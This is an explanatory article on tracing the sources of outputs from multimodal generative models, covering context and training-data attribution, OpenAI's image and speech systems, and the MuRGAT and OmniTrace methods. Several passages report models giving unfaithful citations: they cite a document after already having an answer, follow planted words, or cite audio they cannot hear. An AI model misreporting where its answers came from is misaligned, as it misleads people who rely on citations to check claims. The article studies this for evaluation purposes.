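# Multimodal generative models and the attribution of their outputs

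## What it means to attribute the output of a multimodal model

A multimodal generative model is an AI model that produces content and handles more than one kind of medium, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. Some of these models describe a photograph in words, and others turn a written request into a picture, a song or a film clip with sound. To attribute an output is to say where it came from. A reader may want to know this to check a claim, an engineer to find the training example behind a fault, and a musician to collect a royalty. They use the word "attribution" for several different things. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) explain that even within research on text, one field uses the word for finding sources that support an output, and another uses it for finding the training examples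 that influenced the output.

### How the models produce text, pictures and sound

Developers train a model by running a large collection of text, pictures or recordings through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions improve. A user then gives the trained model a prompt, which may include files, and the model produces an output without changing its parameters. The possible sources of an output are therefore the prompt, which is available in full when the model runs, and the training data, which affects the output only through the parameters.

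Language models read and write sequences of small units called tokens. For Gemini models, a token is about four characters of text, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, adds one to the sequence, and repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end. Software can convert pictures and sound so that they join the same sequence. Google counts 258 tokens for a small image, 32 for a second of audio and 263 for a second of video.

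Diffusion works differently. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) calls it the leading approach for high-quality video, and developers also use it for images and audio. In training, software mixes a clean picture with random noise, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, gives the standard form of the mixture at step *t*:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

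Here x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 over the steps, so the last step is almost pure noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes a little at a time, a process that *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, summarizes as "noise in, data out". The user's prompt goes into the network as an extra input at every step and steers the result.

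Attribution methods also rely heavily on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, arranged so that similar items lie close together. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a Google model that places text, images, video, audio and documents in one shared space. Each embedding contains up to 3,072 numbers, according to the technical paper, also titled *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026). With such a model, a computer can compare a sentence with a photograph, or search millions of recordings for the one closest to a given tune.

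### Four questions about one clip

Suppose the owner of a small ferry company uploads a photograph of a red ferry and a forty-word script to an app and asks for an advertisement. The app returns a fifteen-second video in which the ferry leaves a pier while a woman's voice reads the script, an accordion plays in the background and captions run along the bottom. The clip and the facts given about it below are invented.

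Context attribution means tracing which parts of the prompt a model used to produce its output. In the clip, the ferry's shape and colour came from the photograph, and the captions came from the script. The accordion came from neither, since the owner never mentioned music, so a correct attribution can be "no part of the prompt". Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) make the same point about text in *ContextCite*, where they say that a good method should attribute a statement to nothing in the prompt when the model drew it from its training.

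Training-data attribution means identifying which training data shaped the clip. The accordion does have a source here, somewhere among the recordings that the developer used. The voice has a source there too, separate from its source in the prompt. Its words came from the owner's script, while its accent and timing came from recorded speakers whom the owner has never heard of.

Attributing an output to a model means identifying which system made each part. The app may send the script to one company's speech model and the photograph to another company's video model, or give the whole job to a single model trained on several media together. The owner sees only the app's name. To identify the systems, an investigator needs the app's records or a mark in the file, such as a watermark or signed metadata, but doesn't need to know anything about the training data. For this reason, Gu's survey treats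 attributing an image to a model and attributing it to data as separate topics.

Attributing an output can mean deciding who is owed credit, payment or a legal remedy. If a freelance photographer took the ferry picture and never licensed it for advertising, she may have a claim even though none of her work was in any training set. The accordionist whose recordings shaped the music may have no claim, because he signed a licence that settled the payment in advance. If the voiceover advertises a nine o'clock sailing that does not exist, a stranded passenger will complain to the ferry company, whichever model generated the line. Technical findings matter to such disputes, and *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) presents faster tracing of training images as a step towards schemes that compensate the people who made them. But the legal effect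 of a finding depends on contracts and statutes, under which payment can be owed for a minor influence and not for a large one.

### What counts as a source

The strictest common standard is counterfactual. Something contributed to an output if the output would have differed without it. A leave-one-out test checks this directly by removing one item, rerunning or retraining the model, and measuring the change. For an item in the prompt, this takes one extra run. The ferry owner could delete a sentence of the script and see how the captions change, if at all.

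If a script says that the last boat leaves at nine and the model's captions say that the first boat leaves at nine, a search for passages that support the captions would find nothing. Deleting the line about the last boat would remove the error, which would show that the model had misread that line. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the ability to find misread sources as a main reason to look for the passages that caused an output rather than those that support it.

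For training data the test is far more expensive, because the model has to go through training again. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) writes the effect of training item *i* on an output as a difference:

effect of *i* = V(model trained without *i*) − V(model trained on everything)

V can be any number that describes the model's behaviour, such as its error in reconstructing the output. If the error rises when the model is retrained without item *i*, the item had been helping. Measuring this for every item requires a separate retraining for each one, which *Under the Influence* (2026) calls infeasible at the scale of large language models. Researchers therefore estimate the change in V with influence scores, which approximate the effect of giving an item slightly less weight and require no retraining.

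Even an exact test requires choices. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list three: which behaviour to measure, what change to make to the data, and how to train the model afterwards. They used an image classifier simple enough to compute the effects exactly. When they measured the classifier's raw score for an answer instead of its error, the ranking of the training examples changed significantly. Removing an example also produced a different ranking from giving it extra weight. In the ferry clip, one set of recordings might matter most for the presence of an accordion and another for the melody it plays, and both results would be correct.

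In practice, people often use looser substitutes. One is resemblance, which treats the training item that looks or sounds most like the output as its source. Another is the model's own statement of where its material came from. The accordion tune illustrates how these two can differ from each other and from the results of retraining. The owner asks the app about the tune, and the app replies that it drew on a famous sea shanty. A similarity search through the training recordings returns a café waltz with nearly the same melody. The developer then retrains the music model without the shanty, and the tune stays the same. Retraining without the waltz barely changes it either, because the training set contains six other performances of the same piece. A piano replaces the accordion only when the developer removes a large collection of folk dances, none of which sounds much like the tune.

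By the counterfactual standard, the folk dances contributed and the shanty did not. The waltz is a harder case because removing all seven performances together might well have changed the melody, so the zero from testing a single recording is misleading. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, object to leave-one-out methods in general because they remove one training item at a time and overlook the items' collective effect. The result for the folk dances is difficult for a different reason, since hardly anyone who heard the tune would accept them as its source. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for tracing influence in language models can likewise flag training texts unrelated to the output's content.

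Resemblance is practical to measure because it needs no access to the model, which matters to an artist with a complaint against a company that keeps its model private. For that situation, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, built a method that compares only the generated image and the training images. It came close to methods that use the model's internals. But because it ignores the model, it gives the same answer for a given image whichever model trained on those data produced it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that can list the training data most similar to its output, and states explicitly that the list shows similarity and is not a claim of influence.

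Wang and colleagues measured the gap between likeness and influence for pictures. They used 110 pictures generated by a diffusion model that had been trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs. For each picture, they removed the 500 training photographs that a given method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch, and recorded how much its error on the picture rose. Removing 500 photographs at random raised the error by 0.00351, so retraining alone causes a good deal of change. Choosing them by likeness, using a general-purpose image embedding called DINO, raised it by 0.00476. The most accurate method they tried, which estimates influence from the model itself, raised it by 0.00583. Measured above the random baseline, likeness produced a little over half the increase that the better method did, which makes it a fair way to make a first guess at a source but a poor way to settle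 the question.

The model's own statement is weaker evidence, because a model can produce an answer first and look for a source afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Germany. A model could cite the same document saying "Berlin" whether it took the answer from that document or had already learned it in training and then picked a document that agreed.

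Wallat and colleagues devised a test that can catch some of these cases, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026) reproduced it in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Khan and Bhuyan gave a small open language model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, left the Ledger article in place and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation followed the planted words in 9% to 15% of cited sentences, compared with about 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. Three versions of the model that were trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. Because the researchers planted the words, these figures measure how easily a surface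 match attracts a citation, and the share of false citations in everyday use could be higher or lower.

### How the medium changes the evidence

Text divides naturally into units that can be removed to test their influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues could remove a document, paragraph, sentence or word, and mostly chose sentences. For pictures the usual unit is the whole image, though Zhao and colleagues go down to small square patches. Sound has no such natural units. At Google's rate of 32 tokens a second, one audio token covers about a thirtieth of a second, which is shorter than most notes or spoken words, so an investigator must first choose a length, such as a second, a phrase or a song. In video the unit is usually a clip, because a single frame can't contain a movement. For payment, the artist is also a unit. Removing one song from a large catalogue may change nothing while removing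 the whole catalogue changes a great deal, for the same reason as with the seven waltzes.

Text also allows exact matching. Worledge and colleagues define a test that gives 1 if a stretch of output appears word for word in a source and 0 if it does not. A common phrase occurs in thousands of documents, so they suggest looking for memorisation where a training text both matches the output exactly and strongly influenced it. Exact matches are rare in pictures and recordings, because resizing a photograph alters nearly all its pixels and changing the key of a tune alters every note. When Wang and colleagues picked training photographs by comparing pixels directly, removing them raised the model's error by 0.00359, which is indistinguishable from the result for photographs picked at random. Embeddings work better, but they give a degree of similarity, so someone has to set a threshold.

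The evidence in a picture or a sound is also spread out. Zhao and colleagues compare every patch of a generated image with patches from the training images and add up the scores over the whole picture, so they might trace the pier in the ferry clip to one photograph and the sky to another. They also add up scores over several noise levels, because the early steps of diffusion set the coarse layout and the late steps set the fine detail. The training images that matter may therefore change during a single generation, as *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* points out. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that video adds change over time, often alongside speech, other sound and text.

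Some evidence disappears when content passes from one medium to another. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) tested this with photo captions written by several AI systems. A classifier could tell almost perfectly which system had written a caption, but when image generators drew pictures from those captions, classifiers that saw only the pictures did far worse at identifying the system that wrote them. If the ferry owner's app has a language model rewrite the script before a video model receives it, the finished frames may hold almost no trace of the rewriting, and an investigator would have to ask for the app's logs.

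## From GPT-4 to ChatGPT Images: how one system joins several media

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a language model that accepts images and text and produces text. GPT-4 did not produce images, speech or video. When ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that used GPT-4, began returning pictures in late 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each picture and a separate model, DALL·E 3, drew it. Many people came to believe that GPT-4 was drawing the pictures itself. When ChatGPT spoke, other software read GPT-4's words aloud.

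Each hand-over from one model to another can leave a record that is useful for attribution. OpenAI has since moved much of the work into models it trains on several media together, which have fewer hand-overs.

### The product line from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 and announced it in March 2023, when a few testers could begin giving it images as input. OpenAI released this feature more widely in September, along with the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a report on how it had tested the model and what risks it had found. It had trained GPT-4 on text and images, some from the internet and some licensed. OpenAI did not disclose the model's architecture, size, training method or dataset construction, citing competition and safety.

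DALL·E 3, a diffusion model that generates images from text, followed in October 2023. OpenAI trained it on captioned images from public and licensed sources and added it to ChatGPT as a component, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

OpenAI changed the design with GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network, trained on text, vision and audio together, that processes every input and output. It accepts text, audio, images and video, and generates text, audio and images, but not video. OpenAI held back image generation until March 2025, when its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) described the feature as embedded "deep in the architecture" of the model. *OmniVox* (2025), a study of emotion recognition, reports that developers reached GPT-4o's audio through a separate version with its own access point. OpenAI may well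 have derived several versions from one trained network, but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

OpenAI then gave the image generator its own name. GPT Image 1 reached developers in April 2025, and OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) introduced version 1.5 that December. Version 2.0 came in April 2026, version 2.5 in September and version 2.6 on 4 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the latest version also makes short animated GIFs, and people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's language models have reached the GPT-6 series, and the company's *Deployment safety* page lists their system cards separately from the Images 2.6 card.

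OpenAI has disclosed less about these image models than about DALL·E 3. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers safety checks at length but omits architecture and training data. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the data only in broad terms, as public internet material, material from partners, and whatever users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". Neither card gives the model's size or explains whether it shares parameters with the language model that ChatGPT users talk to. The blog Build Fast with AI reports that OpenAI's researchers would not say whether version 2.0 uses diffusion or produces an image token by token. OpenAI has chosen to withhold these details, whereas Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 Model Card* (2026) states that its image generator uses diffusion, has 20 billion parameters and was trained from April to July 2026, and links to a public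 summary of the data.

### An encoder feeding a language model

The simplest kind of multimodal model is a language model with an encoder attached. The encoder is a network that compresses a picture or a recording into embeddings, which the language model receives along with the words of the prompt and uses to write its answer. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, for example, combines a small language model with separate encoders for vision and speech. It has 5.6 billion parameters in all and outputs only text.

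GPT-4 had a similar set of inputs and outputs, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it worked this way. The company did explain a smaller model of the same type, which wrote captions for DALL·E 3's training pictures. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, began with a language model and gave it a compressed version of each image, F(i), from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. With some notation left out, training maximizes this sum:

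Σ_j log P(t_j | t_{j−k}, …, t_{j−1}, F(i); Θ)

Here t_j is the caption's j-th token, the k tokens before it are its context, and Θ stands for the captioner's parameters. The captioner learns to predict each token of a caption from the preceding tokens and the compressed image. Betker and colleagues compressed the images because each contains many thousands of pixel values, too many to use efficiently.

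The language model doesn't receive any detail of the picture that F(i) omits. The readable records are the picture, the prompt and the finished text. An operator could also save F(i), but a person can't tell from its numbers which part of the picture led to which word.

One of the blind and partially sighted people who tested GPT-4's vision in the app Be My AI complained that the model had confidently described an item that was not on the menu. The model could have misread the photograph or drawn the item from the many menus in its training data, and the answer would look the same in both cases.

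### A pipeline of separate models

ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 was a pipeline. ChatGPT rewrote the user's request as a longer description and sent it to DALL·E 3 in a tool call, a structured message from one program to another. DALL·E 3 turned the description into embeddings with a text encoder, used them to steer the diffusion process, and decoded the result into pixels. In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) remarked how odd it was that users could not prompt the image model directly.

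OpenAI used GPT-4 to rewrite prompts because it had trained DALL·E 3 mostly on long, detailed captions, so the model did best with prompts of the same kind. When Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4 the phrase "a bird scaring a scarecrow", it added details of its own, describing a large, vibrant bird swooping over a sunlit field towards a scarecrow in tattered clothes.

Rewriting a prompt can change the result considerably. Betker and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, and used a version of GPT-4 with vision to judge whether each picture matched the original prompt. It accepted 70.4% of the pictures made from the original prompts and 81.0% of those made from GPT-4's longer versions. The exact gap is uncertain because the judge did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, such as those that specify a number of objects.

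ChatGPT also rewrote prompts to keep them within OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that these changes included removing the names of public figures. If a user asked for a named politician and the removal worked, DALL·E 3 did not receive the name.

The rewritten prompt is the most useful record in this design because it contains everything DALL·E 3 received from the conversation. An engineer can use it to trace the details of a picture to their sources. The bird came from the user and the sunshine from GPT-4. If the background includes a barn that was in neither the user's request nor the rewritten prompt, the image model supplied it from its training.

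Older speech systems worked in a similar way. *OmniVChat* (2026) describes them as cascades, in which one model transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply and a third model speaks it. The record in a cascade is a transcript, which preserves the words but not the speaker's accent or tone of voice.

### A jointly trained model

A jointly trained model does not need an intermediate written description. One network processes all the prompt's tokens, whether they represent words, sounds or pictures, and predicts the output tokens. Other software then converts these into text, sound or pixels. GPT-4o generates its output in sequence like this, though OpenAI has not published a detailed account of how the model represents a picture.

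The developer trains the same parameters on articles, photographs and recordings. OpenAI presents this as a strength, writing that GPT-4o's image generation "can use everything it knows". But it complicates attribution, because an encyclopedia article about herons could influence a drawing of a heron even if the article had no illustration. Neither a search of the training pictures nor a log of the conversation would show that influence.

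During OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's voice mode, the model in rare cases replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A cascade could not make this mistake, because its speech model receives only text. To prevent it, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on samples of approved voices made with actors and added a classifier that cuts off the audio when the voice departs from them. In the company's own tests, the classifier caught every significant departure, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. It does not identify where an unapproved voice came from.

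OpenAI also transcribes these conversations so that it can run its text filters on them. The transcripts are a reliable record of what GPT-4o said. They resemble the ones in a cascade, but GPT-4o did not use them to produce its replies, so they are not evidence of how it produced those replies.

Developers can combine joint training with separate parts. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, a component called the Thinker generates text and another, the Talker, generates audio tokens, so an operator can at least save the text. Ming-Omni, another model that *OmniVChat* covers, sends the tokens of each medium to specialized subnetworks inside one model.

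Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates video and sound together. Google's technical report describes a single diffusion process that removes noise from compressed video and compressed audio at the same time. The same process produces both the image of a slamming door and its bang, so an investigator has no separate sound prompt to examine.

OpenAI's recent image products have brought some hand-overs back. Version 2.0 of ChatGPT Images introduced a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request and can search the web before generating an image. A poster made this way might show opening hours taken from a web page. Those hours come from neither the user's prompt nor the training data, and only a log of the search would show their source.

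OpenAI tested both modes on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Before the final filters, 22.0% of the images broke the rules in ordinary mode and 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to the thinking model being trained to turn such requests into safe ones. A user who receives the safe picture may not realize that the model changed the request.

### How influence crosses from one medium to another

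Text-to-image models learn from pictures paired with captions. The caption determines which words in a later prompt will draw on what the model learned from the picture, so changing the captions can change the outputs even if the pictures stay the same.

Betker and colleagues tested this by training three diffusion models on the same images. One model used only the original web captions, one used mostly short captions from their captioning model, and one used mostly long captions from it. Each model processed about a billion images, counting repeats. The researchers then generated 50,000 pictures with each model and used CLIP to score how well they matched their captions. The two models trained on machine captions scored slightly higher against original captions and much higher against long machine captions. The captioning model also uses CLIP to process images, so the scores may somewhat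 overstate the benefit of its captions. Even so, because the training images were the same, only the captions can explain a consistent difference.

One example in the DALL·E 3 paper is a picture of a white bathtub. Its original text on the web was "now at" followed by the address of a plumbing retailer. The short machine caption describes a modern bathtub on a wooden floor, and the long one adds three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant. Suppose a photographer took the picture, an employee of the retailer typed the text, and the pair went into DALL·E 3's training set. Each time the training software drew an image, it picked a caption at random, with a 95% chance of picking a machine caption. If the bathtub came up twenty times, DALL·E 3 would on average train on the employee's text once and on a machine caption nineteen times.

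Suppose a user asks for a bathroom with pendant lights, and the result draws partly on this pair of photograph and caption. The photographer contributed the lights' appearance. The captioning model linked that appearance to the words "pendant light", since the employee never mentioned lights. The employee's text probably contributed almost nothing, although it might matter for a prompt that names the shop. A leave-one-out test on the pair would measure these contributions together. To separate them, a researcher would have to keep the photograph, change the caption and retrain.

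OpenAI tuned the captioning model on a small set of long descriptions, and the people who wrote them also influenced the captions of every picture in the collection. Their own sentences need not appear in DALL·E 3's training data, so a method that scores only DALL·E 3's training pairs could not be used to identify them.

Errors in the captions also carried over to DALL·E 3. The captioning model was unreliable about the position of objects, and Betker and colleagues blame this for DALL·E 3's trouble with phrases such as "to the left of". The captioning model also invented species names for botanical drawings, sometimes when the correct name was printed on the page, and DALL·E 3 was poor at drawing named species. An investigator who traced a badly drawn flower to the training pictures might find nothing wrong with them, because the error was in the captions.

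Captions are one kind of synthetic training data, meaning data generated by a model. OpenAI also generated synthetic data for GPT-4o in response to problems that outside testers had found. If a developer doesn't record which model made a synthetic example and from what inputs, nobody can trace an output back past that example.

After the release of DALL·E 3, OpenAI let people opt their images out of future training. It computed a fingerprint of each image and used the fingerprints to delete all copies from GPT-4o's training data. But an image fingerprint cannot match a paragraph that describes the picture, or a caption that another model wrote after learning from it, so such text may remain in the training data after an artist withdraws the picture.

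### What an outsider can trace

An outsider, such as a customer or an artist with a complaint, usually has the prompt and the output but not the logs, parameters or training data. The table shows how much that person can work out under each design.

| Design | What an outsider can trace | What an outsider cannot trace |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder feeding a language model | Whether the answer depends on part of a picture, by covering that part and asking again | Whether an error began in the encoder or in the language model |
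| Pipeline | Which details the rewriting added or removed, if the service shows the rewritten prompt | Which model added a detail, if the service hides the rewritten prompt |
| Jointly trained model | Whether the output changes after the removal of a sentence, photograph or recording from the prompt | Whether a detail that is not in the prompt came from training text, pictures or sound |

The tests in the middle column need many repetitions, because the picture from a single rerun without the photograph could differ by chance. Image generators usually start from fresh random noise, and language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so even two pictures from the same prompt differ.

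The owner wants to know why an accordion is playing in the ferry advertisement. If the app is a pipeline and displays its rewritten prompts, the owner may find that a language model added "cheerful accordion music" to the request. If the app uses a jointly trained model, there may be no such text. In either case, the owner cannot trace the accordion to a particular recording in the training data.

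Since September 2026, ChatGPT Images has given its users one more record, the prompt behind a shared picture. Someone who shares a picture can choose to attach the prompt so that other people can try it with their own photographs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). They can then change a word and see how the result changes, but they won't have the original user's reference photographs.

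## OmniTrace and MuRGAT: which parts of a prompt an answer used

The prompt is the easiest source to investigate because a leave-one-out test on it requires no retraining. Suppose the ferry owner gives the finished advertisement to a model that accepts video and sound, and asks when the first boat leaves. If the model answers "nine o'clock", it may have used the captions, the voiceover or neither.

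The owner can ask the model to cite its evidence, which is easy, but Khan and Bhuyan's test with the Joker question showed that such citations are not always reliable. The owner can instead measure how much the answer depends on each part of the clip, which takes many extra runs or access to the model's internal calculations. The MuRGAT benchmark tests the citations models give, while the OmniTrace attribution method estimates which parts of the prompt they used. Both cover written answers about a user's files, not generated pictures or videos.

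### Checking a model's citations

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced MuRGAT in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*. A model receives a video with sound and a question about the video. The model must explain its answer and attach a citation to every sentence about something a viewer could see or hear. Each citation gives a medium and a time span, such as "audio, 0:42–0:46".

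Human annotators or other models then score the answer in three steps. First, they pick out the verifiable sentences, which describe something in the video or its sound, such as "The captions give the departure time as nine." A step of reasoning, such as "therefore option B is correct," is not verifiable and needs no citation. Next, they split each verifiable sentence that has a citation into atomic facts, the smallest claims that someone could check separately. Finally, they check whether the cited segments together fully support each fact and, if so, which segments it needs.

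Coverage is the share of verifiable sentences that have a citation. Recall is the share of facts that the cited segments fully support. Precision is the share of citations that are needed, counting a citation once for each fact it accompanies. The score combines all three:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MuRGAT score = coverage × F1

Suppose an answer contains ten verifiable sentences and gives citations for eight, so coverage is 0.8. Those eight sentences contain 20 facts, and the cited segments support 12 of them, so recall is 0.6. The facts have 30 citations, of which 15 are needed, so precision is 0.5. F1 is then 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55, and the MuRGAT score is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, or 44 out of 100.

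Human annotators scored 80 responses, from four models that each answered the same 20 questions. Ten questions came from WorldSense, which tests how well models interpret video and sound, and ten from Video-MMMU, which uses professional videos with figures and graphs. On Video-MMMU, Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, 86%. It gave citations for 60% of its verifiable sentences, and the cited segments fully supported only 25% of the facts in those sentences. Its MuRGAT score was 16, lower than the 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 72% of the questions correctly.

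The accuracy figures presumably come from a larger set, since a score of 86% is impossible on ten questions. With so few annotated questions, the ranking of the models could easily change. But all four models gave fairly accurate answers with poor citations on Video-MMMU, so the gap between accuracy and citation quality is probably real.

Wan and colleagues also had Gemini models score answers to 100 other questions from each set. On the original 80 responses, the automatic scores correlated with the human ones at 0.86. Much of the agreement seems to come from coverage, which had a correlation of 0.97, versus 0.59 for recall. The automatic method also put Gemini 3 Pro's recall on Video-MMMU at 71%, while the annotators put it at 25%. The new questions may have been easier to cite, or the automatic judge may be too lenient. Until someone settles this, the automatic scores are safer for comparing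 models than for estimating how many citations are sound.

Even a valid citation doesn't prove that the model used the cited segment. Qwen3-VL-Thinking can process images but not audio, yet 32% of its citations on Video-MMMU pointed to audio. On WorldSense, the automatic judge accepted about half of the model's 72 audio citations. The soundtrack may well have supported those facts, but the model had no access to it.

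*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes a more direct test for a model with two inputs. The researchers ask the model what answer each input would support alone, then run it with each input alone. If only one run reproduces the original answer, that input was decisive. If both do, either input was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both together. In the ferry clip, the silent pictures and the soundtrack would probably each produce "nine o'clock".

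### What citations cost in accuracy

Wan and colleagues tried to improve citations by having Gemini 3 Flash write a small program before answering. In the most successful version, the program searched the video for relevant moments, described them and combined the descriptions into an answer. On WorldSense, the MuRGAT score rose from 64.4 to 76.4, but accuracy fell from 66.2% to 60.0%. On average across four versions of the program, the score rose by 9.6 points and accuracy fell by 7.4. A likely reason accuracy fell is that the final step works only from the descriptions, so the model can't use any detail they omit.

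Simply asking for citations had mixed effects on accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro went from 71.4% to 70.0% on WorldSense and from 85.3% to 86.0% on Video-MMMU, but these changes are too small to mean much with 100 questions. Qwen3-VL-Thinking improved from 51% to 60% on Video-MMMU. Longer reasoning raised both the accuracy and the citation score of Gemini 3 Pro on WorldSense, while Gemini 3 Flash's citation score fell from 69.7 to 64.4. Grounding an answer in evidence therefore does not always make the reasoning worse, and any loss depends on the model, the task and the method.

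A model can also add citations after writing an answer, without changing it. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the MuRGAT score from 51.7 to 65.2 on WorldSense but lowered it from 41.8 to 36.9 on Video-MMMU, where models tended to cite introductory frames or irrelevant diagrams for steps of reasoning.

### Measuring dependence by removing sources

A leave-one-out test on a prompt needs a separate run for each source. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed for text, needs fewer. Each run removes a random selection of sources and records *p*, the probability that the model would now give to its original answer. ContextCite then fits a linear equation to the results:

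log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_d·v_d

Here v_j is 1 if source *j* stayed in the prompt and 0 if not, b is a constant, and the weight w_j is the source's attribution score. The left side rescales the probability so that it can take any value, which suits a linear equation. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences.

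The equation assumes that the effect of removing several sources is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. That assumption fails for the ferry clip if the captions and the voiceover both give the time. A leave-one-out test would then give neither any credit, as with the seven performances of the waltz. ContextCite would give each some credit, because some of its random runs remove both.

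Running the removals on a smaller model also saves computing time, but *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller stand-ins gave results less faithful to the original model.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) object that a passage can support an answer and still score near zero because the model learned the same fact in training. They compared how four methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages before and after further training on related material. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

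Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because the passage supports the answer in both cases. But the low score is correct by the counterfactual standard, since the model would have given the same answer without the passage. A removal test is therefore unsuitable for someone who wants to verify the answer, because they still need to see the passage.

### How OmniTrace uses attention

Removal takes a lot of computation for video, because every run processes the whole clip again. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer. A language model processes tokens in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which control how much a new token draws on each earlier position. For each new token, a head assigns those positions weights that add up to 1.

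OmniTrace divides the user's files into source units. A unit is a passage of text, an image, or about one second of audio or video. For each new token, OmniTrace averages the weights over all heads in the last third of the layers. It then adds them up over every position in the unit and every token in a sentence of the answer:

score of unit S for sentence C = Σ_{t in C} Σ_{i in S} a_t(i)

Here a_t(i) is the average weight that token *t* gives to position *i*.

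Finding the single position with the highest weight would be simpler, and it often works for text, where a source is only a few tokens long. But one second of video can cover hundreds of positions, each with a tiny weight. The invented figures below show what could happen when the model writes "nine" in its answer about the ferry.

| Source | Positions | Highest weight at one position | Total weight |
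|---|---|---|---|
| The word "leaves" in the owner's question | 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Second 7, when the caption shows the time | 300 | 0.001 | 0.300 |
| Second 12, when a lamp flashes on the pier | 300 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The position with the most attention is a word in the question. Even within the video, the highest weight on any one position is on the lamp. Second 7 has by far the largest total weight, although no position in it stands out.

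Yan and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they compared the two approaches on 1,000 questions about videos. The question's text held the highest single weight for about 98% of the answer's tokens. When they considered only the video and ranked its seconds by single positions, the ranking matched the evidence people had marked no better than chance.

OmniTrace labels a unit as a source if its score is at least 1.5 times the average of the other units in the same medium. If the other fourteen seconds of the ferry clip average 0.02, second 7 needs a score of at least 0.03, which it easily exceeds. When all the scores are similar, OmniTrace labels nothing, which allows for sentences that did not draw on any particular source.

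### The test with black frames and silence

To test whether the chosen units matter, Yan and colleagues hid them. They replaced each hidden second of video with black frames of the same length, because cutting it out would shift everything after it. They replaced audio with silence, pictures with a black image and text with blank tokens. They kept the model's original answer fixed and calculated how much less probable each of its tokens became. They then subtracted the drop caused by hiding the same number of randomly chosen units.

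The table gives the results of hiding 20% of a recording, or two of the 15 quotes (text passages or images) in a document question. The shares compare OmniTrace with leave-one-out, which needed 16 to 41 extra runs per question. Agreement with people is the chance that OmniTrace ranks a unit people marked as evidence above one they did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Input | Extra fall in log-probability per token, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Share of leave-one-out effect, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Share of leave-one-out effect, MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Agreement with people, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
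|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.016 | 96% | 65% | 0.64 |
| Audio | 0.077 | 77% | 72% | not measured |
| Text and images | 0.351 | 95% | 23% | 0.83 |

The range of 77% to 96% therefore applies only to the model on which Yan and colleagues had chosen OmniTrace's settings. The 96% for video is also a share of a very small effect. Hiding the chosen seconds made each token of the answer only about 1.6% less probable than hiding random seconds did, compared with about 7% for audio and 30% for documents. Neighbouring seconds of video show much the same thing, so the model can often recover the hidden information from the seconds nearby.

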